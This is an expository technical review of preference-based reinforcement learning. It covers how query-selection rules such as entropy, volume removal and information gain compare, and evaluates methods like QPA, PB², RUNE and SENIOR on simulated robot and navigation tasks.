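The most common check is to train on the true reward, but an algorithm that succeeds there can still fail on a learned reward. On one of the datasets that Yuan and colleagues used, in which a one-legged robot had to hop, two algorithms scored 97 and 95 with the hand-written reward. On reward models of the same type, fitted to the same human answers, the first scored 87 and the second scored 2. The second also scored 2 with scripted answers, so human error doesn't explain its failure. The human answers evidently contained enough information for the first algorithm. A second algorithm is therefore worth trying before paying for more comparisons.

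The true-reward check also requires both learners to have the same objective. In Seaquest, the learner trained on the real score reached 12,400, while the one trained on the reward model reached 500. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the gap to the submarine never learning to surface for air. They had hidden the ends of episodes from the learner and replaced them with a penalty smaller than the gain from extra time spent shooting. Better coverage might not have helped, because the scripted teacher's own reward favored staying underwater.

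We need to check whether the fresh policy's predicted and true returns are higher than the old policy's. If only the predicted return rises, the fresh policy has probably found a flaw in the reward model, as in the Atari tests. If neither rises, the old policy may already be the best one for that reward model, as we would expect in a local optimum of the loop. We can measure the true return directly in a simulation, but with a human judge, someone would have to compare the old and new behaviour.

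Ibarz and colleagues came closest to inserting better behaviour when they paired early clips with clips from the expert's recordings and automatically marked the expert's as better. This added 1,000 comparisons to the full budget of 6,800 without extra human judging. Scores rose in three games that are hard to explore, Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge, but didn't change significantly in most others. They fell in Breakout, because the human player wasn't very good. Comparing expert clips with each other didn't change performance. This difference fits the route example, where a question helps only if it compares C with another route. But all of these learners had also imitated the recordings, and the extra comparisons were added before the main training began. The experiment therefore doesn't show that such comparisons can free a policy that is already stuck.

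A more direct test would compare a clip of a stalled walker's current gait with a clip of upright walking from a policy trained on the true reward. The researcher would first check which clip the reward model scores higher. If upright walking already scores higher, the problem is in the policy. If the current gait scores higher, the researcher could collect 20 comparisons between the two, refit the reward model and continue training, while a copy of the run gets 20 ordinary comparisons instead. If only the first run improves, that would point to missing coverage. If the reward model's ranking changes but neither policy learns to walk, better answers aren't enough, and the policy needs help to reach the behaviour.

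Continuing with ordinary questions is easier but less conclusive. The researcher should also train a copy for the same length of time without new answers, since extra practice alone may change the score. A plateau can be misleading in either case. In the route example, the robot could easily go through hundreds of questions without a useful one about C, then change its route after a single answer. A sudden jump in the score after hundreds of unhelpful answers would therefore suggest that the right pair had finally come up, rather than that the learner had needed hundreds of answers.

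## Does choosing the questions carefully save comparisons?

A single well-chosen comparison may free a stalled robot, so a program that finds that comparison early could save hundreds of answers. In one simulation where the reward depended on eight measured quantities, choosing pairs carefully cut the number of comparisons by 41% to 57%. With neural reward models, careful choice has often done little or no better than drawing pairs at random.

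### How the rules score a pair

Most query-selection rules score many candidate pairs and show the judge the one with the highest score. Suppose the program has $M$ reward models that are equally plausible given the answers so far. Model $m$ predicts a probability $p_m$ that the judge will prefer the first clip, and the average of these predictions is $\bar p$. The *entropy* of the answer measures, in bits, how hard it is to predict:

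$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 1 bit when $p = 0.5$ and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. Random choice ignores the predictions and gives every pair the same chance. The other common rules use these scores:

| Rule | Score |
|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | $h(\bar p)$ |
| Ensemble disagreement | $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2$ |
| Volume removal | $1-\bar p^2-(1-\bar p)^2$ |
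| Expected information gain | $h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m h(p_m)$ |

PEBBLE's usual rule is predictive entropy. Disagreement is the variance of the models' predictions.

Volume removal comes from robotics. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used it to teach a simulated car. The program gives each possible reward function a weight, and each answer shrinks the weights of the functions under which that answer was unlikely. The program scores each question by the total weight it expects the answer to remove.

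Information gain is the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy that would remain if we knew which model was right. It equals the expected drop in uncertainty about the models, and is also called *mutual information*. The table below shows the four scores for pairs judged by three reward models.

| Predictions of the three models | Entropy (bits) | Volume removal | Disagreement | Information gain (bits) |
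|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05, 0.5, 0.95 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.135 | 0.48 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.19 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.4 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.034 | 0.21 |

If all three models predict a 0.5 chance that the judge picks the first clip, either answer supports them equally, so it can't show which is right. If they predict 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, the average is still 0.5, but if the judge picks the first clip, their probabilities of being right change from 33% each to 3%, 33% and 63%. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and the models' own entropies of 0.29, 1 and 0.29 bits average 0.52, so the expected information gain is 0.48 bits.

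Choosing pairs by disagreement usually selects similar pairs to choosing by information gain, but not always. Suppose three equally likely reward models each predict the probability that the judge will pick the first clip. Predictions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 show more disagreement than predictions of 0.01, 0.01 and 0.4, but the latter have a slightly higher expected information gain. In that case, the judge will probably pick the second clip, which teaches little, but if the judge picks the first, the model that predicted 0.4 becomes 95% likely.

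### Why two identical clips can win

With two options, the volume removal score simplifies to $2\bar p(1-\bar p)$. It depends only on the average prediction, so it ranks pairs in the same order as predictive entropy. Its highest value is 0.5, at $\bar p = 0.5$.

Every reward model gives two identical clips the same total, so every model predicts a 50% chance of each being preferred. A pair of identical clips therefore gets the highest possible score, even though the answer provides no information. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues proved this for any number of options in *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (2021), and also showed that information gain gives identical clips a score of zero, the lowest possible.

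Nearly identical clips can also cause trouble. Bıyık and colleagues describe a self-driving car that has learned only that its passenger wants to merge at between 20 and 30 miles per hour. Halving the range would mean asking whether the passenger prefers 24.9 or 25.1. A computer could answer that, but a person could hardly tell the two speeds apart. Information gain accounts for this by subtracting the uncertainty that a judge would have even if they knew what they wanted.

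Another partial remedy is to let the judge answer "about equal". In the version that Bıyık and colleagues tested, the judge has a 46% chance of calling identical clips equal and a 27% chance of picking each one. Because the three answers aren't equally likely, the pair's volume removal score is 0.64, below the maximum of 0.67 for three options.

The flaw can also keep a learner stuck in a local optimum of the loop. In the route example, the reward model gives C a 12% chance of beating B, so that comparison has a predictive entropy of 0.53 bits. A comparison between two trips along B has an entropy of 1 bit. A program that picks the comparison with the highest entropy would therefore keep asking about two trips along B, even if it had a stored trip along C.

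Choosing questions by information gain does better only if the reward models give C different scores. If three models score C at 0, 2 and 4, and all score B at 2, comparing B with C has an expected gain of 0.32 bits, against zero for comparing B with itself. A store of 10,000 trips would contain about three along C, so the program could include one in a comparison immediately, instead of after about 1,490 random questions.

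### Planning several questions at once

With all these rules, the program normally chooses greedily, looking only one question ahead. Finding the best sequence of questions is *NP-hard*, meaning that no known algorithm can do it quickly for every large problem. Greedy choice has a guarantee for volume removal, but it covers the weight removed rather than how well the program learns the reward. Bıyık and colleagues have no similar guarantee for information gain.

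The program has a stopping rule. It subtracts a penalty, in bits, from each question's expected gain and stops when even the best question scores below zero. With a penalty of 0.1 bits per question, it would stop when no question had an expected gain above 0.1 bits. In simulations, the program stopped close to the best moment.

Choosing a question can also take longer than answering it. In one of their studies with a real robot arm, the program took about 45 seconds to generate each volume removal question, and several participants complained about the wait. To shorten this time, *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) presents ways of choosing several questions together.

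The simplest batch takes the ten highest-scoring pairs, but these may be nearly the same question ten times. After the first answer, the other nine add little. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, includes a batch method based on a *determinantal point process*, a probability model that favours varied sets. In a standard form, two questions with scores $q_1$ and $q_2$ and similarity $k$ between 0 and 1 have a joint value of

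$$q_1^2\,q_2^2\,(1-k^2).$$

Two questions that each score 1 but have a similarity of 0.9 are worth 0.19 together. Replacing one with a question that scores 0.8 and has a similarity of 0.1 to the other raises the value to 0.63. For larger batches, the same calculation uses the determinant of a table of scores and similarities. But someone has to define similarity, and two clips can look different without differing in anything the judge cares about.

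### Robots with a few known features

Choosing questions carefully works best when designers have already reduced the reward to a short list of features. In Bıyık and colleagues' driving task, the reward was a weighted sum of four features: distance from the centre of the lane, speed, heading and distance to other cars. The program only had to learn the weights, so it could accurately track which weights were still plausible.

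Sadigh and colleagues reported that, in simulated driving, volume removal reached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose questions actively. Bıyık and colleagues compared volume removal with information gain in four simulated tasks, running each experiment 100 times with a simulated judge that sometimes made mistakes. Information gain learned the weights faster in every task, with or without the "about equal" option. The judge also made fewer mistakes on the questions information gain chose, especially the early ones.

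People also rated the information gain questions as easier in all three tasks tested. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and twelve did so for a real robot arm. For each task, they answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which. For the car and the tossing robot, they were also less likely to say that they couldn't tell the clips apart when answering information gain questions, and they preferred the behaviour that the program had learned from those questions.

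These studies show that information gain is the better of the two careful rules, but not how many questions it saves over random choice, because neither group of people answered a random set. The number of questions was also small largely because of the features used in the rewards. In another study of the robot arm, people rated the result of training on one demonstration and 15 volume removal questions above the result of training on five demonstrations. That reward had only three features, whereas PEBBLE's reward network for opening a door had to learn what mattered from 3,000 scripted answers.

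In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) directly counted the comparisons saved. They simulated 30 users of an assistive robot who compared each new control setting with the previous one. Each user's reward was a smooth function of eight outcomes of a setting, such as the effort it demands. The program had to learn both this function and the outcomes each setting would produce. The table shows how many comparisons the program needed to predict the user's preferences with an error rate of 10%.

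| Rule | Comparisons | Saving over random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 958 | – |
| Information gain | 563 | 41% |
| Boundary lookahead | 413 | 57% |

With their own rule, *boundary lookahead*, the program works through the possible answers and outcomes for each candidate question, updates its estimates for each one, and calculates how much uncertainty would remain across a set of other undecided comparisons. It therefore favours questions that help with many later decisions. At two minutes per comparison, the 545 comparisons it saved would have taken a real user about 18 hours.

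The number of comparisons needed depends heavily on which pairs are used for testing. On a test set without the closest pairs, boundary lookahead reached the same error rate after about 50 comparisons. When Park and Collins increased the number of outcomes, boundary lookahead kept its advantage, but the advantage of ordinary information gain shrank. At the highest number they tested, information gain needed more comparisons than random choice. They suggest that it had started selecting comparisons from unfamiliar regions where plausible reward functions disagreed only because each extrapolated differently.

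A designer can also tell the program which features need attention. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the program models how much each feature will influence the person's answer to a particular question. When it chooses questions by information gain, it then favours pairs of clips that differ in the features whose weights it still needs to learn. The designer must first give the program a list of features to choose from.

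### Neural reward models

The evidence is much weaker when the reward model is a neural network. Christiano and colleagues chose the pairs on which an ensemble disagreed most. In some tasks this performed worse than random choice, as Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) point out in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. Ibarz and colleagues tried the same kind of rule on Atari, but it did no better than random choice and slowed the training of the reward model, so they drew clips at random instead.

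In two papers by Lee and colleagues, choosing questions carefully helped a neural reward model on some robot tasks but not others. In the PEBBLE experiments, which used a scripted teacher, choosing by entropy or by disagreement did better than random choice on the four-legged robot, but no better on the walker or the cheetah. In B-Pref, the same two rules again did better than random choice, while rules that only spread the questions over varied behaviour did not. Neither paper reports how many comparisons careful choice saved.

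A better measure of uncertainty might make the benefit more reliable. Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested this in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, using 12 datasets of recorded behaviour, including simulated walking, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen. In the main experiments, a simulated judge answered 60 questions per run, with errors that followed the Bradley–Terry model.

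Their method, PreferenceEKF, replaces the ensemble with a probability distribution over the weights of one network. Storing how every weight varies with every other would take too much memory, so they let the weights vary in only 200 directions. A *Kalman filter*, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity from noisy measurements, updates the distribution after each answer. The program can then draw 100 reward models from it and use their predictions to calculate information gain.

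Zhou and Biyik compared PreferenceEKF with four other ways of representing uncertainty, including an ensemble of five networks. They ran each method once with questions chosen by information gain and once with random questions. PreferenceEKF with information gain predicted new answers best on most datasets. Even with random questions, it did as well as or better than the other four methods, so some of its advantage came from how it learned from the answers rather than which questions it asked.

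The rule for choosing questions also mattered. Only with information gain did all five methods do at least as well as with random questions. Entropy and disagreement each made at least one method do worse. Zhou and Biyik report the benefit as more accurate predictions after a fixed 60 questions, which doesn't directly show how many comparisons careful selection saves. They also trained policies on reward models from all five methods, using the versions that chose questions carefully. These policies had similar scores, equal to or slightly below those of policies trained on the true reward.

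Cercola and colleagues tested Bayesian selection on a small language model with 70 million parameters, using another reward model as the judge. Their program used uncertainty in the last layer of the reward network to choose pairs of responses, while the baseline paired responses at random. After 1,400 comparisons, their best setting predicted the judge's choices with 59.7% accuracy, against 56.1% for random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run.

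Taken at face value, these figures show that the reward model learned more from 1,400 carefully chosen questions than from 3,500 random ones, which is at least 60% fewer questions. This probably overstates the benefit. The random baseline became less accurate with two and a half times as many answers, which suggests a lot of noise between runs, and the figures for careful selection are the best of five settings. In the larger test, the best setting paired strong responses with each other, while the setting that chose the most uncertain comparisons reached only 58.7%. Comparing good answers may therefore have mattered more than resolving uncertainty.

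*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a two-stage rule for choosing comparisons on newer language models and finds that random choice is hard to beat with the same number of comparisons. This may be because a strong model's responses are already so varied and relevant that random pairs are hard to improve on.

### Why the advantage shrinks

Poor estimates of uncertainty are the best-supported explanation. An ensemble of three networks gives only three predictions for each pair, and a program that picks the highest-scoring pairs out of thousands will tend to pick ones whose scores are too high by chance. The networks may also agree about unfamiliar behaviour because they all learned from the same answers, which leaves the program with no disagreement to guide its questions. The results of Zhou and Biyik fit this explanation, since changing the rule for choosing pairs or the way of measuring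 uncertainty changed how well the reward model learned.

But better estimates may not be enough. Park and Collins used a reward model that suited the smooth rewards of their simulated users and tracked its own uncertainty. Choosing questions by information gain still did worse than choosing them at random when there were many outcomes. A careful rule can use up its comparisons on one confusing part of the range of behaviour, while random questions cover the whole range.

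Near-tied pairs explain less of the published evidence than we might expect. The user studies show that they are a serious problem for entropy and volume removal. But Christiano and colleagues and Ibarz and colleagues selected pairs by how much the networks disagreed, which gives a low score to pairs that every network predicts will tie. Most of their tests also used scripted teachers. A teacher that never makes a mistake can rank two strides that no person could tell apart, so entropy may look better in those tests than it would with people.

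A third explanation is that the questions improve the reward model in places that don't affect the policy. When Zhou and Biyik measured accuracy on random pairs of recorded clips, the methods differed more in accuracy than in the policies they produced. During training, a question about two kinds of fall might improve the walker's reward model the most, even though the policy has stopped falling and would benefit more from a comparison of two strides. Hu and colleagues call this mismatch *query-policy misalignment*. None of the scores in this section accounts for it, because they measure what an answer would reveal about the reward, not whether it would change the policy.

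## Should questions show current behaviour or more varied behaviour?

On Walker-walk, a learner trained on answers to 100 questions about its latest behaviour scored twice as high as PEBBLE, whose 100 questions covered a longer stretch of past behaviour. Other researchers trained several policies at once and had a simulated judge compare them, which got a learner out of a dead end in a maze. These results need not conflict, because the tests that favour current behaviour mostly compared it with old behaviour, and several new policies can provide variety without using old clips. Simulated judges gave nearly all the answers in these experiments.

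### The case for current behaviour

PEBBLE picks its questions from stored experience, so some may be about movements that the policy no longer makes. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment. They give the example of a robot that is trying to pick up blocks while its overseer answers questions about not hurting people. They consider questions misaligned when they fall outside the policy's *visitation distribution*, which is how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there.

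One demonstration used a learner that had to cross a flat square from one corner to the other. It could move up to one unit in each direction per step, and the true reward rose as it got closer to the goal. PEBBLE could ask eight questions, one at a time, about clips that each lasted five steps. One version chose pairs at random from the stored clips, another chose the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and a third chose only from recent clips. The first two mostly asked about places the current policy rarely or never went. The third learned the task much better from the same number of answers. Its learned reward discouraged detours more strictly than the true reward did, so a less accurate reward model may have been more useful here.

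On Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, Hu and colleagues also calculated how likely the current policy was to take the actions in the clips that PEBBLE chose, and found that the likelihoods were low. When they restricted PEBBLE to recent clips and changed nothing else, both the likelihoods and the scores rose considerably. They conclude that misalignment is the key cause of poor feedback efficiency, but three tasks are too few to establish this. Their measure is also indirect, since a policy may be likely to take an action in a state that it never reaches.

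### QPA and its error bound

Their method, *query-policy alignment* (QPA), needs only small changes to PEBBLE. In their experiments, PEBBLE chose its questions from the latest 100 episodes, while QPA chose from the latest ten in most tasks and up to 60 in the robot-arm tasks. For the walker, ten episodes cover half the experience gathered between two rounds of questions, while 100 episodes reach back five rounds. QPA picks pairs at random from these episodes, so it needs one reward model instead of an ensemble.

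QPA also changes how the policy learns. The network that estimates future returns normally trains on samples from the whole replay buffer. QPA draws half of the network's samples from the whole buffer and half from recent episodes, so the network trains more on behaviour that the judge has just assessed. When the questions run out, QPA returns to ordinary sampling. The on-policy algorithms of Christiano and colleagues avoid misalignment altogether, but they need many more steps in the simulator.

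Hu and colleagues support the idea with an error bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the reward model's average error over the policy's visitation distribution. Let $\alpha$ be the average error of the network that estimates returns under the learned reward. The average error of the estimated returns, compared with the true ones, is then at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The first term arises because a return adds up the rewards of all later steps, so the reward errors add up too:

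$$\epsilon + \gamma\epsilon + \gamma^2\epsilon + \dots = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

QPA used $\gamma = 0.99$, so an average reward error of 0.01 per step can make the estimated return wrong by 1.

The proof assumes that the policy's visits have the same distribution one step later. This assumption fits a walker with a steady stride better than a learner that starts in one corner and finishes in another. More seriously, the bound covers only what the current policy already does, but to improve, a learner has to know what would happen if it acted differently. In the earlier example, a robot that always took route B could have no error by this measure and never discover that C is better. The bound also doesn't show how many comparisons it takes to make $\epsilon$ small, or that recent questions do this faster.

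### QPA's scores

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE and with SURF, a version of PEBBLE that also trains on the reward model's high-confidence predictions for unlabelled pairs. All three methods received the same number of answers from a scripted teacher that made no mistakes. The table shows means and standard deviations over five runs. Scores for the robot-arm tasks are the percentage of successful attempts.

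| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 60 | 205 ± 103 | 544 ± 105 | 672 ± 129 | 949 |
| | 100 | 389 ± 163 | 611 ± 171 | 803 ± 133 | 949 |
| | 150 | 571 ± 168 | 830 ± 38 | 862 ± 128 | 949 |
| Walker-run | 100 | 234 ± 147 | 400 ± 144 | 468 ± 153 | 832 |
| Quadruped-walk | 1,000 | 491 ± 301 | 458 ± 169 | 670 ± 302 | 925 |
| Humanoid-stand | 5,000 | 28 ± 44 | 45 ± 78 | 79 ± 89 | 503 |
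| | 10,000 | 385 ± 124 | 333 ± 166 | 467 ± 32 | 503 |
| Door-open | 3,000 | 80% ± 40 | 50% ± 42 | 84% ± 15 | 100% |
| Drawer-open | 3,000 | 58% ± 41 | 47% ± 43 | 65% ± 43 | 92% |

With 100 comparisons on Walker-walk, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is more than four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. Its lead over SURF is about two standard errors with 100 comparisons and only about half of one with 150. QPA with 60 comparisons also scored higher than PEBBLE with 150, though by only about one standard error. On Drawer-open, the difference between QPA and PEBBLE is far too small to show which is better. All three methods failed on Humanoid-stand with 5,000 comparisons, so asking about recent behaviour wasn't enough to teach the humanoid to stand.

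QPA also uses mixed replay and cuts each judged pair into shorter ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of questions. Hu and colleagues therefore added QPA's changes to PEBBLE step by step. Asking about recent clips improved the results, and they describe combining it with mixed replay as indispensable. Mixed replay alone helped slightly in some tasks. Cutting up the pairs usually helped.

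Hu and colleagues also tested whether some older clips would help the learner find better behaviour. They drew 20% of the questions from the whole replay buffer in one version and 50% in another. Both versions did worse than QPA on the walking and running tasks. Their explanation is that old data contain high-reward behaviour only by chance, so many of those questions are wasted.

Questions can also show behaviour that is too recent. When QPA chose clips from only the latest five episodes, it didn't always do better, and Hu and colleagues suggest that the clips may have been too alike for the answers to be informative. When it chose from the latest 50, it lost its advantage on Quadruped-run. QPA also relies on its learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, to make the policy try new things by rewarding randomness. Removing that reward made QPA worse, so the method needs some variety in current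 behaviour to work.

QPA also learned notably better than PEBBLE in the Cheetah-run test with 100 human answers.

### The case for several policies

If all the recent clips show the same poor behaviour, comparing them won't reveal anything better. Driss and colleagues designed PB² to avoid this. They published it in 2025 and revised it for the Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2026. PB² trains three policies at once with a shared reward model.

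The *anchor* policy tries only to earn the highest predicted reward. The other two are explorers, which also earn a bonus for behaving in ways that make them easy to tell apart. To calculate it, a network called the discriminator looks at a state and estimates the probability $q$ that a particular policy produced it. A blind guess among three policies would be right a third of the time, so the bonus is

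$$\log q - \log \tfrac{1}{3}.$$

An explorer gets a bonus of 0.99 in a state that the discriminator attributes to it with 90% confidence. The bonus falls to zero when the confidence is one third, and becomes a penalty of 1.20 at 10%. The program rescales these values, limits extreme ones and multiplies them by a weight $\lambda$, which was 0.25 in the walking tasks and 0.5 in navigation. The explorers therefore learn to visit different states from each other and from the anchor.

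An explorer could earn this bonus by doing something distinctive but useless, such as lying in an unusual position. PB² therefore gives the bonus only while the explorer's predicted return is at least about 90% of the anchor's. After each round of questions, the explorers copy the anchor's networks, and the bonus stays off for 5,000 steps so that all three policies can adapt to the new reward model. The explorers then start to diverge again. For the next round, the program takes recent clips from each policy and shows the judge pairs of clips, which can come from different policies.

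A weakness of the 90% rule is that it depends on the zero point of the reward, which comparisons leave arbitrary. If the reward model predicts a return of 100 for the anchor and 80 for an explorer, the explorer gets no bonus. A different zero point could make these returns 200 and 180, and the explorer would then qualify. If the anchor's predicted return is −100, the rule as written requires an explorer to reach −90, which is better than the anchor.

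The rule also discourages explorers from trying good behaviour that the reward model wrongly scores much lower than the anchor's, because they lose their bonus when they try it. PB² is therefore best at finding alternatives that the reward model already rates about as highly as the anchor's behaviour, though it may still find something better while exploring.

### PB²'s results in navigation

The clearest example of PB² helping a learner get unstuck comes from PointMaze, in which a small object has to find its way through a maze. The simulated judge preferred clips that followed the correct corridors. After four answers from the judge, QPA and PB² had learned similar reward models, and both favoured a region in the upper left that was not the best. QPA was still stuck there after 20 answers. With PB², one of the three policies had found a better path by the twelfth answer. Comparisons between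 this policy's behaviour and that of the other two led the reward model to favour the new path, and by the sixteenth answer all three policies were heading towards the high-reward region.

This looks very much like a local optimum of the loop, since QPA stayed stuck even though the questions continued. But one illustrated case can't show how often QPA gets stuck. The scores below are averages over five runs of each method, all with simulated judges. Higher is better, and the scores in 2D navigation are negative because the reward is minus the distance to the goal. RUNE is a method that explores where several reward models disagree.

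| Task | Comparisons | PB² | QPA | PEBBLE | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D navigation | 4 | −211 ± 59 | −406 ± 165 | −324 ± 66 | −360 ± 79 |
| | 6 | −141 ± 49 | −285 ± 160 | −156 ± 41 | −205 ± 110 |
| | 8 | −179 ± 71 | −235 ± 155 | −196 ± 96 | −251 ± 82 |
| | 10 | −127 ± 19 | −112 ± 24 | −165 ± 71 | −147 ± 63 |
| PointMaze | 4 | 64 ± 48 | 36 ± 42 | 62 ± 49 | 72 ± 46 |
| | 8 | 19 ± 4 | 31 ± 37 | 33 ± 31 | 36 ± 36 |
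| | 12 | 85 ± 45 | 64 ± 55 | 81 ± 63 | 58 ± 38 |
| | 16 | 132 ± 29 | 116 ± 19 | 91 ± 60 | 66 ± 39 |
| | 20 | 146 ± 29 | 111 ± 14 | 98 ± 53 | 90 ± 50 |

The best evidence for PB² comes from 2D navigation with four comparisons and PointMaze with 20, where it beat QPA by about two and a half standard errors each time. Most of the other differences between the two methods are about one standard error or less, and QPA had the better average in 2D navigation with ten comparisons.

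At eight comparisons in PointMaze, PB² had the worst average of the four. Its standard deviation of 4 means all five runs had similarly low scores, so having three policies hadn't yet helped any of them. After four more comparisons, the average had risen to 85 and the runs differed widely, which suggests that some had found a good path and others hadn't.

The row for four comparisons in PointMaze shows roughly how much chance matters. Driss and colleagues explain that the learners had only explored without a goal and answered some random questions, so the methods had not had time to make a meaningful difference. Even so, the best and worst averages were 36 points apart, about the same as PB²'s lead over QPA after 20 comparisons. The later lead is more convincing because the individual runs varied less, but five runs are very few.

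The 2D results also don't clearly reproduce the example Hu and colleagues used to introduce misalignment. They found that recent clips worked much better with eight questions in a similar square. Here, PEBBLE had a better average than QPA at four, six and eight comparisons, although the differences are within about two standard errors. Clip length may be one reason. Hu and colleagues used clips of five steps, while the PB² experiments used clips of 20 to 50 steps, long enough to show a complete trip across the square. The learner can still infer the good direction from an old clip of a complete trip.

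### A judge who can't tell similar clips apart

With a perfect judge, PB² and QPA did about equally well on the walking and running tasks. PB² did better when the judge answered at random whenever two clips had similar true returns. In the harshest version of this test, returns counted as similar if they differed by less than 10% of the larger one. For example, the judge would choose at random between clips worth 40 and 37 but correctly rank clips worth 40 and 35. On Walker-walk with 100 comparisons, PB² scored about 750, while QPA scored about 400 and PEBBLE about 350.

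Driss and colleagues attribute this to pairs that are easier to distinguish. But the test measures similarity by reward alone. A person could easily have a preference between a limp and a strange hop that earn the same reward, while this judge would choose at random. The test also forces the judge to choose, whereas B-Pref's Equal teacher, on which the judge is based, can declare a tie. Allowing ties would keep many random answers out of the training data, and QPA might do better as a result.

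It is also unclear why the explorers' clips would differ so much in reward. Explorers get their bonus only when their predicted return is within about 10% of the anchor's, and this judge answers at random when two clips' true returns are within 10% of each other. If the reward model were accurate and on the same scale as the true reward, many pairs of clips from different policies would therefore get random answers. The useful pairs may have been those the reward model got wrong, or those whose clips differed more than the average episodes did.

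### Did the learners get the same amount of practice?

PB² had the same number of comparisons as the other methods, but it may have taken more steps in the environment. In its detailed procedure, all three policies act at every "environment step". The listed total for the walking tasks is 500,000 steps, but it is unclear whether this counts one policy or all three. If it counts one, PB² gathered 1.5 million steps of experience while QPA gathered 500,000.

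Extra practice doesn't take any of the judge's time, so PB² could still be more feedback-efficient, but it makes it harder to tell why PB² did better. A fairer comparison would also give QPA three policies, without a bonus for being different. Driss and colleagues tested something close to this on Walker-walk by setting the bonus's weight, $\lambda$, to zero. The score was lower than with a weight of 0.1 to 0.25, which suggests that the bonus itself helped. A weight of 1 also did badly, probably because it rewarded the explorers too much for being different.

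PB² worked best with three or four policies. With two, the clips were probably too alike, and a fifth brought no significant gain. Driss and colleagues estimate that PB² takes three to four times as much computation as training one policy. That matches their navigation tasks, which took 20 minutes instead of five, but their walking and running tasks took 7 to 21 hours instead of half an hour to two hours, roughly ten times as long. They trained the policies one after another, and training them in parallel could be considerably faster.

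### Other ways to find new behaviour

*Dueling posterior sampling* uses the learner's uncertainty to vary its behaviour. The learner keeps a probability distribution over what the judge might want and how the environment responds to actions. For each question, it draws two complete guesses from this distribution and runs the best policy for each, and the judge picks the better of the two resulting episodes. If the answers so far leave open whether a route is good, the route will have a high value under some guesses, and the learner will try it. As the answers rule out more guesses, the two policies become more alike.

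The revised PB² experiments include a posterior-sampling baseline. It did better than QPA in navigation when there were few comparisons, although Driss and colleagues call the two similar. This suggests that a learner may not need a discriminator or a permanent population of policies to benefit from varied behaviour. QPA also looks like a weak baseline in these tasks.

RUNE adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward itself. It trains several reward models and gives each step the reward

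$$\bar r(s,a) + \beta_t\,\sigma(s,a),$$

where $\bar r$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the predictions, and $\beta_t$ is a weight that shrinks during training. If three models predict 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for a step, the standard deviation is 0.24. With a weight of 0.05, the bonus is about 0.012, so RUNE nudges the policy towards uncertain behaviour without overruling the predicted reward.

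This works only as long as the reward models disagree about behaviour the judge has not seen. Driss and colleagues warn of *ensemble diversity collapse*, in which the reward models end up making nearly the same predictions, so the bonus disappears even for unseen behaviour. A population of policies avoids this problem because the discriminator compares what the policies do instead of what the reward models predict. In PointMaze, RUNE scored no higher than PEBBLE from 12 comparisons onwards.

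*Proximal policy exploration* (PPE) is a compromise between recency and variety. It encourages the policy to explore poorly covered behaviour close to what it already does, and it selects a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar clips for comparison. Like QPA, it focuses on behaviour near the current policy because errors in the reward model do the most harm there. Unlike QPA, it deliberately extends the range of behaviour covered by the comparisons instead of waiting for the policy to move there.

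*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) looks for pairs of clips that are easy to judge. From a random set of candidates, the program keeps the pairs in which the robot arm moves a lot, then chooses those in which the direction of movement differs most between the two clips. It finds the direction with a statistical method that identifies the main line of movement, but not which way the arm travels along it. Unless the program corrects for this, it can treat two movements in the same direction as opposite.

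SENIOR also rewards the arm for visiting positions that are common in the stored comparisons but rare in its own experience. In one task, this led the arm to concentrate on the area around a door lock, while an arm trained with RUNE showed no clear preference for that area. But behaviour that has never been compared gets almost no bonus, so this part of SENIOR wouldn't lead the arm to a completely new route.

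The average success rates below are for six Meta-World tasks after a million steps, with 250 or 1,000 answers from a scripted teacher. MRN is a two-level method that adjusts the reward model according to how well the network that estimates returns predicts the teacher's answers.

| Method | Average success | Window Close | Door Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 53% | 60% | 82% |
| QPA | 53% | 26% | 90% |
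| MRN | 54% | 66% | 60% |
| RUNE | 60% | 80% | 54% |
| SENIOR, added to PEBBLE | 86% | 98% | 92% |
| SENIOR, added to MRN | 97% | 100% | 98% |

QPA did no better than PEBBLE on average here, even though its questions were more recent. With five runs per task, one run that fails completely lowers a method's score by 20 points, so we shouldn't read much into any single task's result. But the average suggests that QPA's advantage with the walker may not carry over to robot arms. Ni and colleagues found that both parts of SENIOR helped. The choice of pairs mattered most on Door Lock, and the exploration bonus mattered most on Handle Press.

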